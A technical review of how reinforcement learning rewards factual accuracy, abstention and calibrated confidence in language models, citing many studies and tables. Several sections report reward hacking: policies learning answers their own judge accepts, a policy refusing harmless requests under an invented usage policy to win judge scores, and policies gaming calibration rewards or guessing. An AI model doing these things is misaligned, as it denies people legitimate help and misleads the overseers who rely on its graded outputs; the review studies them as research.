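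Oddly, the confidence score depends on the size of the largest group, whether or not the original claim belongs to that group. If the original answer says a dissertation was written at Harvard, but 18 of the 20 repeated answers are "Carnegie Mellon", the Harvard claim still scores 0.9. The method mainly rewards a model for writing about topics on which its answers are stable. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024) instead has the model evaluate each claim directly, after extra training to make its confidence match its accuracy. It targets errors the model makes despite having the relevant knowledge.

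Neither approach can detect a stable false belief. Suppose a model's training data ended in 2017, when Jacob Zuma was president of South Africa. If asked 20 times who the president is, the model would probably answer "Jacob Zuma" every time. That answer would get a confidence score of 1, even though it has been wrong since Cyril Ramaphosa took office in 2018. Conversely, a model may give the right answer about a rare fact only occasionally, so its confidence is low and training steers it away from the topic.

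### Rewarding what the base model can already get right

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents KLCF, a method meant to avoid both false claims and needless silence. The base model, which has only been pretrained, answers each training question eight times, and another model extracts the claims and checks them against a copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist for that question. KLCF also uses the supported and refuted claims to train a truthfulness model, which starts from the same base model and learns to score claims without looking anything up.

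All of this happens before reinforcement learning starts. During training, the main part of the reward is

$$R = \kappa\,\frac{C}{C + X + M} + \gamma\,\frac{C}{C + X} + \mu\,T$$

where $C$, $X$ and $M$ are the numbers of checklist items that the answer states correctly, contradicts or leaves out, and $T$ is the truthfulness model's average score for the answer's claims. The best weights were 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. For example, an answer that gets 6 of 10 items right, contradicts 1 and omits 3, with an average truthfulness of 0.8, earns 0.15 + 0.21 + 0.40 = 0.76. Smaller terms cover format, length and general quality.

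The results for Qwen2.5-14B show why the reward needs both parts. LongWiki, a test from *HalluLens*, measures precision as the share of claims that are supported and recall as the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32.

| Reward | *FActScore* | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% |
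| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% |

With the truthfulness model alone, the policy made fewer mistakes but gave much less information. An even simpler reward, based only on the model's own estimate of whether its claims were true, cut recall on another test from 61.4% to 23.2%. The checklist counteracts this loss of information by rewarding the policy for including facts that the base model has already produced.

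In KLCF, the model judges only partly from its own knowledge, since claims are labeled true or false according to Wikipedia. But the base model already had most of the knowledge needed to apply those labels. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, it was right 81.0% of the time after seeing a few examples, compared with 83.5% for the finished truthfulness model. The main practical advantage is speed. Scoring an answer took about 2 seconds, while *FActScore* took about 11 with its searches.

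The gains may be smaller than they appear, for two reasons. First, Qwen2.5-72B both labelled the training claims and graded the final answers, so the policy may have learned some of Qwen's mistakes. Second, Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted about 17% of the 14B model's claims. These claims probably include many rare facts, but they were left out of both the checklist and the truthfulness model's training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reinforce the base model's errors and does not teach new facts.

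### Errors that the judge and the policy share

A judge from another company can catch a policy's factual errors only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

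These figures allow a rough estimate of a judge's false positive rate. Suppose a judge accepts any answer that matches its own, and is wrong on half of the questions that the policy gets wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge accepts 30% of the policy's errors. With a starting accuracy of 30% and a TPR of 90%, the formula for fixed verdicts gives a final accuracy of about 56%, and the remaining errors are those that both models make.

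Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Ten such judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones by the usual formula for correlated votes, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). The overlap was stronger among the most accurate judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found similar overlap between LLM judges and decision models, a different kind of automatic grader. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model.

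### How training exploits these errors

The correlations above come from models not trained to fool a judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, examined what happens when training does select for errors that a judge accepts. Qwen3-4B had to answer grade-school math problems without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. It judged its own answers, and Zhou then trained it on those verdicts with DPO. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

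Other models also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A Gemma judge accepted 76% of them before training and 92% afterwards. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree did not solve the problem. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 44% to 65%, and it reached 73% when Zhou used their joint verdict as the reward.

The judge's false positive rate was 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure. The judge could solve 93% of these problems on its own, but seeing a proposed answer first had biased its judgments.

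The judge's knowledge limits how well this remedy works for facts. A judge that answers first accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its error rate on the questions the policy gets wrong. That limit was 7% in the mathematics experiment. If a judge knows only a fifth of the obscure dates the policy gets wrong, the limit is 80%. The actual rate would be lower if the judge's wrong dates differed from the policy's, but then the judge would also reject many correct dates. In a related test on code, answering first helped the larger judges but made the weakest one less reliable, because most of its solutions were wrong.

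Zhou found no inflation on TruthfulQA, the study's only factual test, which asks about common misconceptions. But the policy already answered 89% of those questions correctly, so few wrong answers could have passed as correct. The risk of inflation is greater for obscure facts, where accuracy starts low, and Zhou did not test those.

### Do reasoning judges hold up better?

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. The researchers used scores from a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its 0 to 9 scores on general instructions. These smaller models then supplied the rewards for training three policies, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results.

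Policies trained with non-reasoning judges soon showed ordinary reward hacking. Their training judges gave them almost perfect scores, while their scores from the gold standard fell. Larger judges delayed this, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Policies trained with the best reasoning judges kept improving by the gold standard too, and their scores rose steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

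A Llama-3.1-8B policy learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented usage policy that forbade them, and add text praising its own refusal. All of the roughly 100 outputs the researchers inspected followed this pattern. Warning against it in the gold standard's instructions did not help. The same strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark called Arena-Hard, where the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The judges' instructions asked for accuracy, but the judges still rewarded responses that cited hallucinated usage policies.

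Tests on fixed sets of answers gave little indication of these problems. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold standard before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement before training | Gold standard's final view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Poor |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with grading criteria for each question | 89.7 | Poor |
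| Reasoning, 8B, trained on the gold standard's scores only | 86.0 | Poor |
| Reasoning, 4B, also trained on its written reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, also trained on its written reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement of the five, yet policies trained with it scored far better with the gold standard than those trained with the 14B judges. A fixed test covers the kinds of answers that existed when it was built, so it can miss new kinds that a policy finds during training. Whitehouse and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in mathematics, where the reward model that led a public leaderboard raised the policy's accuracy by less than 1 point.

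Their reasoning judges produced real gains, which they could confirm because the competition problems had known answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues had no answer key for open-ended requests. The gold standard's scores kept rising while the policy learned to refuse, and the researchers discovered this only by reading the outputs.

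## How should short factual answers be rewarded?

A policy can learn to fool an LLM judge that relies only on its own knowledge. If a question has a short answer, such as a name or a date, developers can store the right answer in advance and have the verifier compare each new answer with it. They then have to decide how to compare the answers and how much to reward a wrong answer relative to "I don't know". The relative reward largely determines whether the trained policy guesses.

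### Comparing an answer with a reference

Exact match accepts an answer only if it matches the stored reference character for character. If the reference is "Carnegie Mellon University", exact match rejects "carnegie mellon university." because of the lower-case letters and the full stop. Normalised match usually converts both strings to lower case and deletes punctuation and articles, so it accepts that answer but still rejects "CMU". Developers can add aliases to the reference, but they are unlikely to think of them all. A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference, so it wrongly accepts "Harvard, not Carnegie Mellon University".

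The alternative is to show a language model the question, the reference and the new answer, and ask whether the two answers mean the same thing. Such a model will usually accept "CMU". The reference supplies the fact, so the task is much easier than judging an answer without one. But the model can be too lenient, and Kalai and colleagues warn that model graders may occasionally accept a bluff.

No method of comparison can make up for a wrong answer key, and even keys written by experts contain mistakes. Keys also go out of date. If developers stored "Jacob Zuma" in 2017 as the president of South Africa, the verifier now rewards that answer and rejects "Cyril Ramaphosa". Ambiguous questions are another source of error. "Who won the 2019 World Cup?" has at least three correct answers, because England won the men's cricket tournament, South Africa the men's rugby and the United States the women's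 football. If the key contains only one of them, the verifier marks the other two wrong. A true answer can also fail because it is vague. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but a verifier would reject "sometime in autumn" if the key gives the exact date.

### The incentive to guess

If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, a guess never scores lower than abstaining. When the policy's best answer has probability $q$ of being correct, answering earns $q$ on average, so even a 1 in 365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

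Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a version of the argument published in *Nature*.

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, the average reward for answering is

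$$q - L(1-q) = (1+L)\,q - L$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and abstaining earns 0, then answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being correct, $q$, exceeds $L/(1+L)$. This threshold is 50% for $L = 1$, 75% for $L = 3$ and 90% for $L = 9$. Some exams work this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold and the penalty in each question. They argue that no single model can be best if the penalty is unstated, because higher penalties favor more cautious models.

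The confidence threshold above which answering earns more expected reward than abstaining depends only on the gaps between the three rewards. If correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers earn $r_c$, $r_a$ and $r_w$, the threshold is $(r_a - r_w)/(r_c - r_w)$. We can use this formula to compare experiments that use different reward values.

Verifier errors move the threshold, because what the policy needs is acceptance rather than truth. Answering pays when the chance of acceptance exceeds the intended threshold $t$, which means

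$$q > \frac{t - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

With $L = 1$, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, the real confidence threshold for answering is 43% rather than 50%. With an FPR of 50% or more, guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining, so the penalty doesn't discourage it. A strict verifier can discourage even correct answers. If it accepts only 45% of correct answers and no wrong ones, a policy that is certain of its answer averages 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1, so it would do better to always abstain.

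This may explain a result in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with $L = 1$. With a language model as the verifier, the policy answered 56.6% of test questions correctly and 19.4% wrongly. With a simple matching rule instead, the policy abstained on about 96% of the questions and got the rest wrong.

### What rewards for "I don't know" gain and lose

The right-or-wrong reward in *TruthRL* gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-way reward differs only in giving 0 for an abstention. In GRPO, this difference changes what the policy learns from a question it cannot answer. If one of four sampled answers is "I don't know" and the other three are wrong, the right-or-wrong reward gives all four an advantage of zero. The three-way reward gives the abstention +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58.

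Wei and colleagues trained models on questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, then tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. The table shows the average results for Llama-3.1-8B when it answered from memory and when it had retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Setting | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | None (untrained) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
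| From memory | Right-or-wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| From memory | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With documents | None (untrained) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents | Right-or-wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents | Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

As the theory predicts, the policy trained with the right-or-wrong reward stopped abstaining. When it worked from memory, its correct answers rose by 4.6 points and its wrong answers by 10.2. Compared with that policy, the three-way reward cut wrong answers by 42.8 points and correct answers by 5.7. With documents, the reductions were 28.9 and 7.8 points. The tradeoff was somewhat worse for Qwen2.5-7B. From memory, its wrong answers fell from 61.4% before training to 12.9%, and its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

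The three-way policy mostly abstained when it should have. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the right-or-wrong policy was wrong on nearly all of them.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using CRAG with documents. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 moves the threshold for answering from 25% to 50% confidence. Wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4%, while correct ones barely changed, from 57.7% to 56.6%. Raising the reward again to 0.5, for a threshold of 75%, reduced wrong answers to 15.8% but also reduced correct ones to 50.5%. Most of the extra abstentions in that second step replaced correct answers, which is expected because a 75% threshold favors abstaining even when the policy is probably right.

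A more elaborate reward did not help. Before training, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and labeled the question unknown if none was correct. Abstaining on an unknown question then earned +1. Wrong answers rose slightly, to 21.9%. The researchers suggest that the labels went out of date as the policy's abilities changed during training.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results with smaller models. The study used MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" to the four options. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

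| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Qwen3-4B | Granite-3.3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

At a reward of −0.5, neither model ever abstained, which makes sense because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, exactly the threshold. At 0, Qwen's share of correct answers was almost 10 points lower than the untrained model's, and it didn't make noticeably fewer mistakes. Only the highest reward reduced its errors much, and it lost about one correct answer for every error it avoided. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

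Granite's collapse into answering "I don't know" to every question is too large to be chance. A better policy was available, since the version trained with a reward of 0 answered 21 of every 100 questions and got 15 of those 21 right. Once every sampled answer is "I don't know", GRPO can no longer train the model to answer again.

The opposite problem occurred with competition mathematics. The untrained Granite model abstained on just 0.03% of the problems, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce. The trained model got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning the model first on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, this model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Errors were 8 percentage points lower than without the fine-tuning, but correct answers were 31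 points lower.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward for abstaining with a check on the reasoning. A correct answer earns 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. With these values, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being correct is above two thirds. GPT-4o-mini splits the policy's reasoning into atomic claims and compares them with retrieved text, and the policy earns up to 1 more point depending on the share of claims that are supported.

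After training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was tested on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions about obscure facts. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Correct answers stayed at about 1.7%, or 5 of the 300 questions, so the whole improvement came from replacing wrong answers with refusals. The model still answered far too often. It was right on fewer than 3% of the questions it answered, although the reward for the final answer favours answering only when the probability of being correct is above 67%.

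The claim checks seem to have contributed little. Ren and colleagues also trained the same model with the *TruthRL* reward, which ignores the reasoning, and got 61.0% wrong answers and 37.7% refusals. With a second model, Skywork-OR1-7B, the *TruthRL* reward led to fewer wrong answers than *KnowRL* (56.0% against 60.3%).

### Rewarding stated confidence

A policy can also answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving users to ignore answers below whatever level they choose. To train this, developers use a proper scoring rule, which pays the most on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts it from the usual reward for correctness:

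$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence, and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with 80% confidence earns 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability $q$ of being correct, the average reward is $q^2 - (c-q)^2$. This is highest when $c = q$, where it equals $q^2$. The policy can therefore increase its reward both by stating its confidence accurately and by finding an answer that is more likely to be correct.

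This reward can be derived from the threshold scheme. A policy that states 80% confidence would answer at every threshold below 80% and abstain at every threshold above it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rescales the threshold reward to keep the penalty finite, then averages it over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, which gives the formula above.

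The balance between the two terms matters. With the Brier score alone, the best possible average reward is $-q(1-q)$. This is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a policy can get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Counting the Brier score twice leaves a milder version of the problem, because the best average reward is then $q(2q-1)$. This is negative when $q$ is below 50%, so on hard questions a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward than an honest attempt.

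In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that models do learn this trick. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages, with two passages removed from each.

| Reward | Correct, easy questions | Correct, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
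| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the trained models wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the Brier score also reduced accuracy to almost zero on one mathematics dataset, though it did no visible harm on another.

Even a well-balanced reward trains the policy to estimate how likely the verifier is to accept an answer, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be true. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (its TPR) and 20% of wrong ones (its FPR), the policy earns the most reward on average by stating 20% confidence in an answer that is certain to be wrong and 90% in one that is certain to be right. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that grading errors can distort confidence in this way.

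Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with the combined reward. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the typical gap between its stated confidence and actual accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 22 for a model trained on correctness alone. Its accuracy was also higher, at 75.5% compared with 70.5%.

### Making one model follow any threshold

Wu and colleagues had first tried the more direct method that Kalai and colleagues propose, of putting a threshold in the prompt and penalising wrong answers accordingly. It failed because the policy abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often when instructed to guess.

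*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If a group contains one correct answer and three wrong ones, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty cancels out in any group with only two kinds of outcome. It affects the advantages only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 raises the abstention's advantage from 0.30 to 0.89. Groups like this were rare and became rarer during training. Because of this division, the thresholds given above for *TruthRL* and the other experiments with GRPO are only rough guides to what a policy will learn.

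He and colleagues removed the division, but large penalties, such as the 9 for a wrong answer at the 90% target, then dominated the updates. They therefore gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training. By the end, a correct answer at the 90% target earned 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, which kept the threshold at 90%.

They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and HotpotQA, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstentions increased from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the policy answered rose from about 68% to 81%, about 9 points short of the highest target. When they put the division back, the target again had no effect on the policy.

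### Answers based on supplied documents

When a prompt includes documents, the verifier can check whether the cited passage supports the answer, as well as whether the answer is correct. It can also check whether the policy refuses when the documents don't contain an answer. A refusal then indicates missing evidence rather than a gap in the policy's knowledge.

In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models in two stages. The first used only questions that the documents could answer. A statement earned 0.5 if it contained the reference answer, and a second model checked whether the cited documents supported it, adding 0.5 if they did and subtracting 0.5 if they didn't. A correct statement with a bad citation therefore earned nothing, like a wrong one. The second stage mixed in unanswerable questions and gave up to 1 point for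 refusing them, judged by similarity to a standard refusal. On answerable questions, the model earned 0.5 just for not refusing.

Suppose the policy can always give one correct, well-cited statement when the documents contain the answer. It would earn 1.5 for answering an answerable question and 1 for refusing an unanswerable one, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance that the documents contain the answer is above 40%. Wrong statements carry no penalty of their own, so this scheme discourages guessing less than *TruthRL* does.

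Sim and colleagues evaluated three models on three datasets, averaging each model's scores for correctness, refusals and citations. Training raised this average by 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and by 7.0 points for those that don't. For Qwen3-8B on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, the refusal score rose from 42.0 to 66.7 and the citation score from 74.7 to 88.0.

Some models got worse. The correctness score of the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-4B on ASQA fell from 62.5 to 51.3. The non-reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B had answered only 1–4% of questions before, but afterward it answered all of them, including those it should have refused.

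### Questions without a stored answer

All of these rewards need questions with stored answers. That excludes many questions people ask, including those about recent events, disputed matters and anything that needs a long explanation. Training on stored answers can still help with such questions if the policy learns a general habit of abstaining when it is unsure.

There is some evidence that the reduction in wrong answers extends to tasks that differ from the training data. The *TruthRL* policy was trained on CRAG, but it also made fewer mistakes on grade-school mathematics, where wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and correct ones rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. *KnowRL* used English sources, yet the DeepSeek model's wrong answers on a Chinese version of SimpleQA fell from 68.3% to 58.3%, with correct answers almost unchanged.

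The habit carries over less well to obscure facts. After training on mathematics alone, Wu and colleagues' model was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on SimpleQA, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank from 82 points to a still large 46. The model was right only 5.8% of the time, slightly less than before training, and on at least 40% of the questions it gave a wrong answer with 50% confidence or more. The larger of He and colleagues' two models had similar trouble on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. It abstained more than a model trained on correctness alone, but its answers fell short of the requested accuracy by 37 points on average. Under the researchers' scoring, it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

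These tests also all use questions with stored answers, since the researchers could not otherwise have scored them automatically. They do not show whether a policy that outputs "I don't know" when asked for a birthday would also leave the birthday out of a biography.

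## Does training on maths and code answers make models more or less factual?

Most RLVR has used maths problems and programming tasks, and its reward does not penalise false statements made before the final answer. A solution that credits a theorem to the wrong mathematician earns full reward if its last line is right. This training also includes no requests for birthdays or biographies, so the reward stays the same if the policy gets worse at those. It could get worse because the same network produces every kind of answer, so a habit that earns reward in maths, such as always committing to a definite answer, may carry over to other questions.

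### Comparisons of released models

Early reasoning models seemed to confirm the worry. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models from early 2025 with non-reasoning models of the same size from the same companies. The models answered open-ended questions from six benchmarks, including requests for biographies. An automatic evaluator, VeriScore, then split each answer into claims and checked them using Google Search.

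| Model | Trained to reason? | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | No | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 38.3% | 27.3 |

Both reasoning models were less precise on all six benchmarks. QwQ made about 5 more supported claims per answer, but these figures imply that it also made roughly twice as many unsupported ones. R1 gave a smaller amount of correct information. When GPT-4o judged general quality, it still preferred the reasoning models' answers in 68% of comparisons for QwQ and 55% for R1.

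On short questions, the same DeepSeek pair shows the opposite result. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA correctly, compared with 23.8% for V3. On TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions, R1 got 79.0% and V3 76.8%. Both findings can be true because a model can get better at answering single-fact questions and still include dozens of doubtful claims in a biography. R1 may also have gained some accuracy by guessing where V3 abstained.

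Yao and colleagues tested twelve pairs in all. The table groups them by how the reasoning model learned to reason and shows the range of accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Training for reasoning | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, then RLVR | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| RLVR only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Worked examples only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

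The models in the last row learned to reason only by imitating the written reasoning of stronger models, so RLVR can't be the direct cause of their losses. The first row doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR either. One of its four pairs is a single model, Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched on and off. Another is R1 and V3, which differ in their worked examples and preference-based rewards as well as in RLVR.

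Some of the largest reported losses may not reflect a loss of factual accuracy. Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, asked models which of two candidate answers to a question was correct. V3 was right 70.6% of the time and R1 51.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 11.6%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so this model probably failed for some other reason, such as answering in the wrong format.

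In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that meets a strict standard, in which a single, specified change improves reasoning and reduces factual reliability while the starting model, test questions and everything else are held fixed. None of the 58 sources they reviewed met this standard, even without its requirements for preset thresholds and uncertainty estimates. As they point out, this leaves the question open and doesn't show that the training is harmless.

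The three RLVR-only pairs come closest to such a test on the factual side, because each compares a pretrained model with the same model after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell in all three. But Yao and colleagues found that these models were prone to repeating the same flawed reasoning, or to giving a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. Either fault can make a model fail a question even if it still has the knowledge to answer it.

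### Refusals before and after training

There is stronger controlled evidence for a narrower effect, that models become less likely to say when they can't answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four small models before and after reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The unanswerable test questions were either maths problems missing necessary information or questions nobody knows the answer to, such as "where are all aliens located?" Every model refused fewer of these questions after training. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of unanswerable maths problems fell from 30% to 8%.

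Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Three of the models refused 70% to 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1% to 9% after ordinary training. The refusal rate of the fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, rose only from 16% to 35%. Accuracy on solvable maths problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, but by up to 10 on a set of 40 problems.

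The high refusal rates may be misleading, because all the answerable questions in the evaluation were maths problems. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual set. The reward could encourage something like this, because refusing has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the model's estimated chance that a question is unanswerable exceeds its estimated chance of answering correctly. For obscure facts, its chance of answering correctly is tiny.

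Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, looked for the same effect in Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy from each stage of post-training. Their benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises or missing context. Training on example answers and then on preferences made the model abstain more often in most of these situations. The RLVR stage then made it abstain less. The larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 gave consistent results.

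The benchmark's best-known result, an average drop of 24% in abstention, is weaker evidence about RLVR because it comes from two other models, s1 and a distilled version of R1, which were trained on written examples of reasoning. Their reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite. In one case, s1 made up the missing context of a maths problem and then solved the completed problem.

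These experiments show one way RLVR can make a model less reliable, since answering an unanswerable question is a factual failure. They don't show that RLVR makes a model worse at recalling facts, such as people's birthdays.

### Reasoning can help a model remember

RLVR also teaches models to reason at length before they answer, and this can help with facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can answer with or without reasoning, so that the model's stored knowledge was the same in both cases. On simple questions that need no logical steps, reasoning increased the share answered correctly, and the gap was often larger when a model had many attempts. With up to 100 attempts per question, reasoning in some cases nearly doubled the share that a model got right at least once.

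Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Full reasoning raised accuracy further because it also brought up related facts that helped the model find the answer.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports similar gains for newer models. Among facts that Gemini 3 Pro had stored, reasoning improved recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. Reasoning helped much less with facts the models had never stored, recovering only 5% to 15% of them.

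The related facts can be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the intermediate claims with a search-enabled model and found that reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer. The invented facts may not have caused the errors, since a hard question could produce both. Comparing a model's answers with reasoning on and off also can't reveal any harm that training did to both modes, because they share the same weights.

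### Proposed causes

Li and Ng give three theoretical reasons why rewarding only final answers might cause hallucinations. One is that the updates are noisy. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$ and earns 1 or 0, the average update is proportional to $p$ and its variance to $p(1-p)$. The variance relative to the square of the average is therefore proportional to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

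This is 1 when $p$ is 50% and 99 when $p$ is 1%. On a hard question, most samples leave the policy unchanged, and the rare success changes it a lot. That can make training unstable, but it isn't clear why the instability would favour false statements over true ones.

Li and Ng also argue that the policy has to keep its answers varied to find the rare correct ones, which increases the risk of false ones. However, they assume in their proof that the policy keeps exploring, and don't show that real training forces it to.

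The remaining argument is that training can get stuck in false local optima, because a policy that always gives the same wrong answer earns a reward of 0 every time and so gets no signal to change. But this explains why training leaves existing errors in place, not why it would create new ones. All three arguments are also about the questions used in training, so they do little to explain how training on maths could make a biography less accurate.

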